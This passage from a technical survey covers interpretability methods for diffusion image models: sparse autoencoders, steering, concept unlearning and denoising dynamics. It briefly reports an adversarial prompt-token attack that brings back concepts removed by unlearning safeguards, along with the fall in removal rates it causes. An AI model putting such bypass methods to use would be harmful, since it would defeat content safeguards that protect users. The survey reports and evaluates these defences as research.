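Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a safeguard on these fingerprints. It compares every token in the prompt with stored fingerprints of risky and harmless concepts. If a token looks risky, the safeguard lowers that token's scores in the image-to-text block before the softmax, and does so more readily in the heads most sensitive to the risk. On 100 explicitly sexual prompts, it cut the number of images flagged by a nudity detector to 45.9 per cent of the original, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best of six existing methods. On Qwen-Image, another diffusion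 transformer, it cut the number to 38.0 per cent. It changed images from ordinary prompts only slightly.

These figures measure the effect of the image-to-text block over many images, which the example pictures can't do. But almost half of the flagged images remained on Flux, and the figures don't show why. The safeguard may have missed some tokens or lowered their scores too little. The content may also have reached the image through harmless-looking words, which can carry part of a risky word's meaning because prompt tokens exchange information in the text-to-text block. It may also have bypassed the attention weights through modulation. Helbling and colleagues describe how Flux's double-stream layers are modulated by a vector made from a CLIP summary of the whole prompt and the noise level, and attention maps don't show what this vector contributes.

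## What do sparse autoencoders find inside a U-Net?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each direction stands for. It can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which an attention map can't do because it starts from a word. Several groups began training SAEs on U-Nets in 2024, after SAEs had produced many readable features in language models.

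### A dictionary for SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al., 2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. The SAEs were trained in the one-step setting, so there was no need to choose which step to study.

The model's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn and kept the four blocks whose removal changed the images most. They then trained a separate SAE on each block's update, which is the difference between the residual stream after the block and before it:

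ΔD = D_out − D_in

A feature in this dictionary therefore describes only what one block adds to the output of earlier blocks. The training data came from images generated from 1.5 million captions. For each block, an image gives 16 × 16 update vectors of 1,280 numbers, for a total of 384 million vectors across all images. The largest dictionaries had 5,120 features. At first only 10 could be active at each image position, but the best later versions allowed 160.

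To test the SAE reconstructions, Surkov and colleagues regenerated 100 images with a block's update replaced by its reconstruction. The table gives the results with 10 active features. The last two columns show specificity, the average CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate the same feature or the same neuron.

| Block | Apparent role | Variance explained | Change in image (LPIPS) | Specificity, SAE features | Specificity, neurons |
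|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 73.7% | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 58.8% | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 64.2% | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture, style | 67.1% | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The block with the best reconstruction, down.2.1, also had the largest change in the image, so explained variance is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters. To keep this error out of their experiments, Surkov and colleagues left the original update in place and added a multiple of a feature's direction f to it:

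ΔD′ = ΔD + A · f

A holds one strength per image position, so they could paint a feature onto a single region.

The dictionaries also worked in settings they were not trained for. Explained variance stayed high through SDXL Turbo's four-step process and through 20 steps of the ordinary SDXL model, and the active features changed little from one step to the next. SDXL Turbo is derived from SDXL, so the two networks probably still have much in common, and transfer between them is less surprising than between unrelated models. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on one layer of the transformer Flux-schnell.

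SDXL normally runs with classifier-free guidance, which combines a pass with the prompt and a pass without it. Guidance doesn't amplify a shift d that is the same in both passes. Adding a feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other shifts the guided prediction by (1 + w)d + wd, or 7d at a guidance weight of w = 3. Consistent with this, a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when Surkov and colleagues added it in both passes, even at twice the strength that worked in the prompted pass alone. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other worked best.

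### What the four blocks do

Surkov and colleagues drew heat maps of where each feature was active, made it stronger or weaker, and switched it on alone in its block with an empty prompt. For a prompt that described a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, switching off one feature in down.2.1 removed the strings of lights, and switching off another removed the tents. The features in up.0.1 changed shadows, hair texture and the glow of the background lights. Features in up.0.0 matched small parts such as buttons and collars, and had an effect only where the surrounding image suited them.

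They also measured some of these differences. Images that up.0.1 features produced from an empty prompt scored 0.20 for CLIP similarity to the word "texture", more than photographs of real textures (0.18) or random images (0.13). When they strongly suppressed up.0.1 features, pixels changed by 125 on average inside the active region and by 27 outside it, on a scale that runs to 765. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116, so its features affect the whole picture. (The caption of their table lists the two regions in the reverse order, which contradicts their text.)

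The features in mid.0 often marked positions, such as the lower right of a face, and changing them had only subtle effects. This is unexpected, because the block is at the U-Net's narrow middle, where edits in h-space work well. However, the experiments used different models, and the h-space methods changed the whole activation instead of one feature of one block's update.

From these results, Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition, mid.0 adds some low-level meaning, up.0.0 fills in details and up.0.1 adds colour and texture. They call this a preliminary hypothesis. It comes from studying the blocks separately, and a proper test would have to trace how features in one block affect those in the next.

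### Moving features between images

Their main causal test, RIEBench, transfers features from one generation to another:

1. Generate two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig.
2. Have a segmentation model mark the bunny in one image and the pig in the other.
3. Rank the features by their share of all feature activity in the pig region minus their share in the bunny region.
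4. Generate the bunny image again, adding the features that rank highest and subtracting those that rank lowest.

A successful transfer increases the picture's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original low. The benchmark has 296 pairs in nine categories, such as changing a colour, a pose or an object. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with individual neurons and with a simple form of activation steering, which adds the pig's entire update and subtracts the bunny's. At a given LPIPS distance, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere.

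Surkov and colleagues also found simple steering highly effective. As they transferred more SAE features at normal strength, the result approached that of simple steering, because all the features together add up to roughly the whole update. The SAE's advantage is that a researcher can transfer only part of the update. The test didn't include a fixed direction averaged over many images, which is the usual method in language models.

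The transfers also tested the roles of the blocks. Most features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most features selected for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect on composition. The two prompts in a pair usually describe nearly the same scene, so composition features probably cancel out in the ranking.

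### Who labelled the features

GPT-4o wrote captions for the features in down.2.1, but its captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory. For each feature, it was given images with no activation, increasing activation and the highest activation, and summarised what the active ones had in common. CLIP scored the captions 0.21 against images that activated the feature, 0.12 against random images, and 0.25 against images generated from the caption itself. Images made by switching on the feature with an empty prompt scored 0.19, although GPT-4o hadn't seen them. This is good evidence that the features in this block have the effects their captions describe.

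Many features did not activate reliably for the concepts in their captions. Surkov and colleagues took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption and found that the feature was active in 60 per cent of the images on average, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts. A feature captioned "sneakers" may therefore stay inactive in some images of sneakers, so its inactivity is weak evidence that an image contains none. The captions may also be wrong.

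The sloth examples come from the most active features on one prompt, which favours clear cases. Surkov and colleagues also show the first and last few features of each dictionary, which are effectively a random sample because training starts from random weights. In down.2.1 these include luxury kitchens, brooches, eyewear, sneakers and yarn, along with vaguer ones such as "handling or manipulating various objects". Many are consumer products, probably because of the web images behind the training captions. Other blocks have less obvious themes. Three of the images that strongly activated the last feature in mid.0 came from captions about a Thor comic book, a camera's flash drive and a truck carrying bicycles.

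### Reading photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used SAEs to compare what different layers represent. They added a little noise to existing photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and averaged each layer's activations over the image. They then trained a separate SAE for each layer and noise level, with 32 active features per image.

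Using photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, researchers found the ten images that activated each feature most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers, with a lower value meant to show a purer feature. A layer in the U-Net's second half, up_ft1, did best with 8.59, and the middle layer scored 9.48. This is a weak measure because the breeds are numbered arbitrarily. Five images of breed 1 and five of breed 2 give 0.5, while five of breed 1 and five of breed 37 give 18, although the two sets are equally pure. Ten images chosen at random would score about 10, so even the best layer was only slightly better than chance.

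Two other tests support the ranking of the layers. GPT-4o judged 47 per cent of the top features in up_ft1 to be fine-grained, against 25 per cent in the middle layer, though Kim and colleagues warn that its answers are noisy. A small classifier identified the breed with 88.6 per cent accuracy from up_ft1 and 70.0 per cent from the middle layer, but it reads the layer's activations directly, so its accuracy is evidence about the layer, not the SAE's features. None of these tests involves changing a generated image.

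### Removing a style or an object

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAE features to stop a model from generating a chosen concept. They worked with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object that comes with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one SAE on a block that mainly affects objects and another on a block that mainly affects style. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on activations from all 50 denoising steps. The reconstructions captured about 80 per cent of the variance.

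To find the features for a concept c, they computed a score for every feature i at each step:

score = μᵢ(images with c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(images with c) − μᵢ(other images) / Σⱼ μⱼ(other images)

Here μᵢ is the feature's average activation. If three features average 6, 2 and 2 on images of butterflies and 1, 5 and 4 on other images, the first has a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Style removal used a single feature at each step, and object removal used 1.9 on average.

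During generation, wherever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method replaces its activation fᵢ with

fᵢ′ = γ · μᵢ(images with c) · fᵢ

where γ is negative. With an average of 2, an activation of 3 and γ = −5, the new value is −30. The method thus pushes the activation far in the opposite direction, whereas removing the feature would only require setting it to zero. For styles, γ = −1 was enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately for each one and used values from −1 for towers to −30 for cats.

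A classifier then checked whether the concept was gone and whether everything else was still recognisable. The table gives percentages for SAeUron and three of its nine baselines, which edit the model's weights.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
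| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |

SAeUron had the best average of all ten methods for styles. For objects it came second to SalUn, and removing an object often damaged the style of the picture. Its success with styles also depends on the SAE's training prompts, which named the benchmark's own styles and objects. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8 per cent of those and 51.0 per cent of the others.

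Cywiński and Deja also tested an attack that searches for a few extra prompt tokens to bring the concept back. Style removal was robust, but the success rate of object removal fell sharply. They argue that the object was still absent and that the classifier mislabeled the images, because the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. In the published version, they also removed nudity.

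### Detecting a concept and suppressing it

The benchmark favours strong interventions because it counts a removal as successful whenever the classifier fails to recognise the concept, even if the image is ruined. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, therefore used a vision-language model to look for artefacts such as grey blobs. It found them in 57 per cent of images after object removal with SAeUron and in 2 per cent of images from the unmodified model. The median setting of γ pushed 27.6 per cent of activation values outside their original distribution.

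Cassano and colleagues' alternative uses the SAE only to find the object. They mark the positions where a selected feature is more active than usual, along with neighbouring positions, and replace the activation at each with one from a random unmarked position in the same image and step. They tried this with SAeUron, with Surkov and colleagues' SAE, and with two SAEs trained with concept labels. These two are *SAEmnesia* (2025), which ties each concept to a single feature, and G-SAE, which adapts a method for language models.

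| SAE | Artefacts, negative multiplier | Artefacts, replacement | Object removed, negative multiplier | Object removed, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The gap between the two approaches was wider in human ratings than in the vision-language model's. On a set of 150 images, 18 annotators found artefacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's images and 10 per cent of those made by replacement, compared with 39.5 and 14 per cent in the model's ratings.

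These results support the claim that SAE features locate objects well, at least in the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. On SDXL Turbo, neither method removed the object in more than about 14 per cent of images, which fits the difficulty with deletion that Surkov and colleagues reported. Replacement also did not consistently protect against the attack. Under attack, SAeUron's removal rate for objects fell from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent without replacement and from 84.6 to 28.3 per cent with it.

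### Would a simpler direction do as well?

Training an SAE needs no labels, but choosing the features does. Cywiński and Deja used 20 labelled prompts for each style and 80 for each object. A difference of means at each step could be computed from the same prompts without an SAE. Training their two SAEs took 28 and 59 hours on one graphics card. Since style removal relies on one feature at each step, a single direction might work equally well. None of their nine baselines tests this, because those methods edit weights, add adapters or change the prompt's encoding. In language models, simple methods have often beaten SAE features at steering. For replacement, a linear probe could also mark the positions.

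Labels also improve the SAEs themselves. In Cassano and colleagues' comparison, SAeUron averaged 82.3 per cent across the three object scores, G-SAE 89.9 and SAEmnesia 91.5, all with negative multipliers. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses concept identity during training to separate the activation patterns of different concepts. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead uses one dictionary across U-Net blocks and denoising time.

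When the concept is known in advance, an SAE competes with methods that use the same labels and less compute. Its distinctive use is finding concepts that nobody listed beforehand, which removal benchmarks can't measure because they test only concepts chosen in advance.

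## Do residual-stream methods work on diffusion transformers such as Flux?

Residual-stream methods work on Flux, but they need corrections that language models rarely require, and the evidence for steering with dictionary features consists of example images. Most of the dictionaries described so far came from U-Nets, whose blocks work at different resolutions and have fairly distinct roles. All 57 of Flux's transformer blocks represent each token with 3,072 numbers. Language models also keep the same vector size from block to block, so these methods should suit Flux better than they suit a U-Net.

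### The path of a vector through Flux

Flux generates a compressed version of the image, which a separate autoencoder turns into pixels. Each image token covers a patch of 2 × 2 positions with 16 values each, or 64 numbers, and an input layer expands these to 3,072. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image has 64 × 64 tokens. Text and image tokens pass through the 19 double-stream blocks in separate residual streams, and Flux then joins them for the 38 single-stream blocks. After the last block, Flux drops the text tokens, and an output layer converts each image token from 3,072 numbers to 64, which are the predicted velocity of the patch.

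Every block uses the kind of adaptive normalisation that Peebles and Xie tested. A scale s and a shift d act on the normalised input of the attention or feed-forward operation F, and a gate g scales its output. In Flux, all three depend on the noise level and a summary of the prompt. If a researcher adds a steering vector αv to a token's residual-stream vector h just before a block, αv stays in the stream because the block only adds to h. It also changes what the block computes. LayerNorm divides by σ, the standard deviation of the token's values, so the input to F changes by roughly (1 + s) · αv / σ, and g then scales F's response.

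Suppose αv adds 1 to some dimension. The input to F rises by 0.5 when σ = 2 and s = 0, but by only 0.06 when σ = 20 and s = 0.2. These numbers are invented, but Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found that the vectors in the stream of FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of Flux, grow about tenfold over the denoising steps. Unless the researcher scales α to the stream, steering therefore affects a block's computation much more at early steps than at late ones.

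A steering vector or an SAE can attach to Flux at several points, and the effect of the gate and the scale differs between them:

| Attachment point | What a direction describes there | What Flux does to an added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder's output | The prompt | Processes it in every block as part of the text |
| Stream between two blocks | Everything that earlier blocks have written | Keeps it, and rescales it at the input of each later block |
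| One block's update (output minus input) | What that block adds at that step, gate included | The same, from the next block on |
| Output of attention or feed-forward layer, before the gate | What the layer computes | Multiplies it by g, which changes from step to step |
| Vector that sets s, d and g | The noise level and the prompt as a whole | Applies the change to all tokens at once |

An SAE on the text encoder reveals little about the image network. According to Shabalin and colleagues, the 2025 method Concept Steerers places its SAEs for FLUX.1 Dev there, so it controls the conditioning but does not examine the generation process.

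The logit lens has no direct equivalent in Flux, because the model's output layer has no vocabulary. Applying that layer to a patch's intermediate state gives 64 velocity values, which include the noise as well as the image, and the layer's scale and shift vary with the step. Text tokens never reach the output layer, so this can't be done for the text stream. ConceptAttention's concept tokens are a partial substitute for a vocabulary, since they supply a list of words to compare with each patch.

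### Dictionaries for FLUX.1 Schnell

Shabalin and colleagues compared three ways of finding interpretable units in Flux: sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a newer dictionary method called inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), and individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. They generated 256 × 256-pixel images with Flux Schnell in a single step, so the network's input was always pure noise and a prompt. For each SAE, they collected activations from 30 million image-stream tokens.

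They trained at blocks 9 and 18 of both the double-stream and single-stream parts. Most experiments used double-stream block 18, which is the last double-stream block if numbering starts at zero. About half of the model's parameters come before this point, because double-stream blocks need two sets of weights.

A standard SAE failed here. More than 99 per cent of its features were dead, meaning they almost never activated, and adding the usual loss term to reduce dead features did not help. The reconstructions still captured over 60 per cent of the variance. The SAE failed because the variance of the activations was far more concentrated in the first few dozen principal components than is usual in a language model. An SAE can reach a low error by describing only those components.

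Shabalin and colleagues addressed this by whitening the activations. They subtract the mean, rotate the activations onto their principal components, and divide each component by its standard deviation. If two components have variances of 100 and 1, a dictionary that reconstructs only the larger one captures 99 per cent of the variance. After whitening, both have a variance of 1, so the same dictionary captures only 50 per cent, and training pushes the SAE to represent the smaller component as well. With whitening, fewer than 30 per cent of the features were dead. Dividing each of the 3,072 original dimensions by its own standard deviation, without the rotation, worked about equally well.

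ITDA skips the training of an encoder and uses real activations as its dictionary:

1. Take a batch of activations and try to rebuild each one as a sum of a few dictionary entries.
2. If the error for an activation exceeds a threshold, add that activation to the dictionary.
3. Continue with the next batch.

This takes minutes, and a researcher can trace every entry to one patch of one image. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations of block 18 better than the SAEs did.

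### Labels from pictures

Shabalin and colleagues compared how easy the units were to interpret by adapting automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a feature and another checks the description. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that most activated each feature, with the active regions painted blue, and asked it for a common pattern. The same model then looked at single images and scored the description from 0 to 1, with instructions to give vague descriptions lower scores. The SAE in this test had about 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

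SAE features and ITDA entries scored about the same, and neurons generally scored lower. Some neurons scored extremely well, though, and these tended to respond to a connected region with a fixed meaning.

The SAE didn't score higher than ITDA on the automated measure, but visual inspection showed a difference. ITDA entries mostly represented general attributes such as colours, textures or regions of the picture, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats or faces and covered more of the relevant pixels. A researcher who wants to change an object would therefore prefer the SAE.

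The test was also limited to images that activate a feature strongly, so a high score means only that the description fits those images. It did not check whether the feature stays inactive in other images, or whether it becomes active whenever the described thing appears. When Surkov and colleagues tested the second question on SDXL Turbo, features often stayed inactive for prompts that matched their captions. Shabalin and colleagues add that their pipeline may reward simple properties such as colour. They also cite earlier work that found interpretable SAE features even in transformers with random weights, so a readable label is not proof that the model uses a concept.

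### Steering with the dictionaries

To steer the image, Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction to the image stream at block 18, within a chosen rectangle of the picture. Features often had the effect that their most activating images suggested, but only when the prompt was already related to that effect. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They take this to mean that directions work only within a neighbourhood of related images. The vector may instead have been too weak to overcome the prompt information already in both streams, and they report no systematic test of steering strength.

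They steered during the first five of seven steps, because steering at all seven produced visible artefacts. The artefacts may come from the copy of the vector that stays in the residual stream. Flux's sampler updates the image by adding the step size times the velocity. If part of the steering vector passes straight to the output layer, it adds the same pattern to the velocity of every steered patch at every step, and these additions accumulate. With seven equal steps, stopping after five would leave out two sevenths of the pattern, and the last two steps could also correct some of the accumulated error. Nobody has tested this explanation on Flux.

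Subtracting features worked less well than adding them. It removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts.

The SAEs were trained only on activations from pure noise, but the steering was also applied to partly denoised images. Some of the limits may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the model.

Surkov and colleagues also chose layer 18 of Schnell. Its activations were larger than those of other layers, and it consistently had a strong effect in exploratory experiments with ablation, patching (replacing activations with those from another image) and simple steering. They did not publish those results. That two groups chose the same layer is some evidence that it matters, although both also had practical reasons to look there.

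Their SAE reconstructs the block's update instead of the whole stream, and it has 12,288 features, of which 20 can be active at a time. They trained it on a random tenth of the 4,096 image positions from each of a million prompts, about 410 million vectors in total. To steer, they add the scaled feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards.

That last choice greatly affects the dose, because adding the vector after each of 39 blocks puts 39 copies of it in the final stream, compared with one in the other group's method. The choice also weakens the experiment as evidence about layer 18, because later layers receive the vector directly and may respond to it in ways unrelated to layer 18.

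Their example pictures show the intended changes in Schnell with four steps and in FLUX.1 Dev with 25, although the SAE was trained only on single-step activations from Schnell. Dev imitates the result of classifier-free guidance in a single pass per step, so the researchers didn't have to decide how to treat a second, unprompted pass. The transfer suggests that at least some directions keep their meaning across noise levels and between the two models. Neither group measured how often steering works or compared SAE features on Flux with a plain difference of means.

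### Noise and content in the same stream

The few large components that spoiled the first SAEs raise the question of what else the stream carries. A study of smaller image transformers offers a possible answer. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, start from the fact that a diffusion model can predict the clean image or the velocity, and a formula converts one into the other. If r is the share of the clean image in the mixture, then

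xᵣ = r · x₀ + (1 − r) · ε

velocity = x₀ − ε = (x₀ − xᵣ) / (1 − r)

If a pixel has a clean value of 0.6, noise of −1.0 and r = 0.5, its noisy value is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and its velocity is 1.6. A network that predicts the clean image only has to output 0.6, and the formula combines this with the known −0.2 outside the network. A network that predicts the velocity has to output 1.6, so information about the noisy value has to survive through all the blocks to the output layer. Liang and colleagues call this requirement residual-stream burden. It means the same vectors have to hold both a copy of the noisy input and the model's representation of what the image shows.

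How much the network must carry depends on what it is trained to predict. In 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs (768 numbers each), 8 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance of the clean image. The same share of the velocity's variance takes 668 directions, because the velocity includes noise, which varies equally in all directions.

Liang and colleagues trained transformers with 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional residual stream directly on such patches. They then fitted linear probes to the stream to predict which of 1,000 classes an image belonged to, without giving the transformers a class label during this test. The table gives FID (lower is better) and the probes' accuracy before the last block at three noise levels.

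| Model | Route of the noisy input | FID | Probe, 25% noise | Probe, 50% noise | Probe, 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the clean image | Formula outside the network | 10.19 | 25.3% | 27.5% | 22.8% |
| Predicts the velocity | Residual stream | 139.83 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Predicts the velocity, with 16 local streams per token | Local streams, next to a shared workspace | 8.07 | 25.5% | 27.8% | 22.9% |

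SiHC, the model in the last row, gives each 4 × 4 part of a patch its own stream. Attention and feed-forward layers work on a combination of these streams. Three other velocity models, which send the noisy pixels to a separate decoder at the end, had FIDs between 6.33 and 13.31. Probes on these three were also far more accurate than probes on the plain velocity model.

On its own, the contrast between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plain velocity model generates images very poorly and a failed model may have bad representations for many reasons. The more persuasive experiments changed only the capacity for carrying noise, which was evidently what limited the velocity model. When Liang and colleagues replaced the single stream with four, using almost the same amount of computation, the velocity model's FID fell from 139.83 to 25.36, while the clean-image model's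 fell only from 10.19 to 9.78. Adding a direct connection from the noisy input to the output, with a learned weight that started at zero, lowered the velocity model's FID to 9.99.

Depth also matters, and in a model that predicts velocity, the layers just before the output are a poor place to look for content. The researchers passed 2,048 images through the models with 128 different noise samples each and measured how much the activations changed with the noise alone. At 50 per cent noise, this variation rose from 0.039 at block 10 to 0.085 at block 12 in the velocity model, but fell from 0.043 to 0.015 in the clean-image model. The probes were most accurate before the last layers, at 35.1 per cent for the clean-image model and 6.8 per cent for the velocity model.

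Flux also predicts velocity and has no separate pixel path, but carrying the noisy input should take up much less of its residual stream. Each token has to carry only 64 noisy numbers in a stream of 3,072 dimensions, while the transformers in this study had to carry 768 in a stream of 768. A linear copy of 64 numbers takes up at most 64 directions, which is roughly the size of the subspace in which Shabalin and colleagues found most of the variance. They list an encoding of the noise as one possible explanation, along with positional embeddings and CLIP image embeddings. They also note that the noise explanation is hard to reconcile with the few live features of their first SAEs, which seemed interpretable. A direct test would keep the prompt fixed, vary only the starting noise, and record which components change.

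If the explanation is right, the noise affects some tools more than others. It has little effect on a difference of means, because independent noise averages out, shrinking about tenfold with 100 images in each group. A probe on a single image lacks this averaging unless it averages over tokens, as the probes in this study did. An SAE minimises squared error, so it will reconstruct noise as readily as content if both vary equally. Whitening changes the balance between them.

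### Do linear directions follow from the architecture?

All these methods assume that concepts correspond to directions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that in transformers this is a necessity and not just a regularity. Their argument concerns language models, and it rests on four conditions:

| Condition | Does Flux meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each layer adds its output to the residual stream | Yes |
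| Attention's value and output matrices act linearly on the stream, as does the output layer | Only for a fixed noise level, prompt and normalisation |
| All positions share the same weights | In single-stream blocks; double-stream blocks have separate weights for text and image |
| A linear output layer gives a score for each word in the vocabulary | No, it gives 64 velocity values per patch |

The theorem then considers a feature that occurs in several contexts and that a linear layer can decode. In that case a vector u exists for which u · h depends only on the value of the feature. If two contexts have the same value, then

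u · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

Suppose u = (1, 0) measures whether a sentence is about France, and sentences about Paris and Marseille give the activations (2, 5) and (2, −3). Both score 2 and differ only in the direction perpendicular to u. Saurez and colleagues conclude that everything relevant to the feature lies in the same subspace in all contexts.

The theorem assumes that a linear layer can decode the feature, and the existence of a direction for it then follows almost by definition. The theorem doesn't show that a network has to make any given concept linearly decodable. The proof also treats the split of h into a relevant and an irrelevant part as unique, which is true only if the relevant part has to lie along u.

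Their experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the architecture matters. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. So, at least in this toy task, a model with a nonlinear output doesn't need linear directions.

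The results on language models are less clear. Saurez and colleagues used the activation of a class name, such as the name of an animal group, as the direction for that class, then used these directions to classify descriptions that didn't contain the name. With six groups, the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B got 84 per cent right and the best one in GPT-2 Small got 25 per cent, not far above chance, although both models meet the four conditions. GPT-2 Small may not have learned the answers, since it got only 35 per cent when scored on its text output. In that case, the result depends on what a model has learned as well as on its architecture.

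Flux has no vocabulary, so a central part of the argument does not apply to it. A language model has to score many more words than its residual stream has dimensions, and Saurez and colleagues argue that this forces words to share directions for common attributes. Flux has 64 outputs and 3,072 dimensions, so its output layer does not force this sharing. The theorem could at most guarantee directions for the values of a patch, not for concepts such as "dog".

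Attention still acts linearly on its normalised input, but the adaptive scale changes which direction in the stream it responds to. If a head responds to u = (1, 1) and the scale 1 + s is (1, 1) at one step and (2, 0.5) at another, the effective directions are (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.86. In theory, directions can therefore turn as denoising proceeds. Surkov and colleagues' single-step features still worked when reused over 25 steps, which suggests that the turning is modest for the features they show, though other features may fail.

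Whether Flux has usable directions therefore has to be tested on Flux itself. Saurez and colleagues predict that a word's activation points in the same direction as the activations of contexts that express it. ConceptAttention relies on a related similarity in Flux, between the attention outputs of its concept tokens and those of the matching image patches. But the concept tokens take in information from the image as they pass through the layers, so their outputs are not directions fixed by the word alone.

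## When during denoising is the content of an image fixed?

The denoising step matters for every tool that reads or steers a diffusion model, because the activations change with the noise level and the image becomes harder to change as denoising proceeds. Even a well-fitted direction may therefore do little if added after the layout has settled.

The arithmetic of sampling partly explains why late edits do less. If the network's predictions otherwise stay the same, a constant shift Δ in the predicted noise from level t to the end of DDIM sampling changes the finished image by

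√(1 − aₜ) / √aₜ · Δ

With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this is about 6.1Δ for an intervention that starts at level 600 of 1,000, and 0.7Δ for one that starts at level 200. A late intervention can still alter details, but moving an object would take a much larger shift.

With DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image before the first step, so in one sense the content is fixed from the start. Experiments can measure when researchers can first read the content from the activations, and when interventions stop changing it.

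### Reading the layout at the first step

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied both questions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate SAEs at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps, on three blocks at or near the U-Net's narrow middle. To label the features, they generated 40,000 images and used detection and segmentation models to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if its active region overlapped that object's outline with an IoU above 0.5.

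They then used the labels to predict where each object in a prompt would appear:

1. At each image position, find the most active features and convert their labels into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings.
2. Compare this vector with the vector for a noun in the prompt.
3. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold.

On 5,000 new prompts, the regions predicted from the middle block at the first step matched the objects in the finished images with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the model's provisional picture showed nothing recognisable at that step. The predictions improved up to the middle step and then levelled off, which suggests that the layout is mostly settled by halfway through denoising.

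An IoU of 0.26 is low. Marking the whole picture scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, though on different images. The levelling off may also be partly due to the reference outlines, which Tinaz and colleagues found were often less accurate than their own late predictions.

### What an intervention can still change

The interventions are stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues divided denoising into early (the first 40 per cent), middle (the next 40 per cent) and final stages, and edited the network's middle block in one stage at a time. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the directions of its features there and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters, and located the objects in the resulting images with a segmentation model. To change the style, they added one feature, such as "cartoon",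 at every position. They tested three such features on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Distance from original image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
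| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(These are the values in the paper's own tables; its text swaps the early and final success rates for style.)

Style edits made in the early stage rearranged the whole scene without applying the style. Middle-stage edits changed the style and left the objects in place. In the final stage, only small textures changed. A middle-stage attempt to move a book instead turned a teacup in the target area into a second book.

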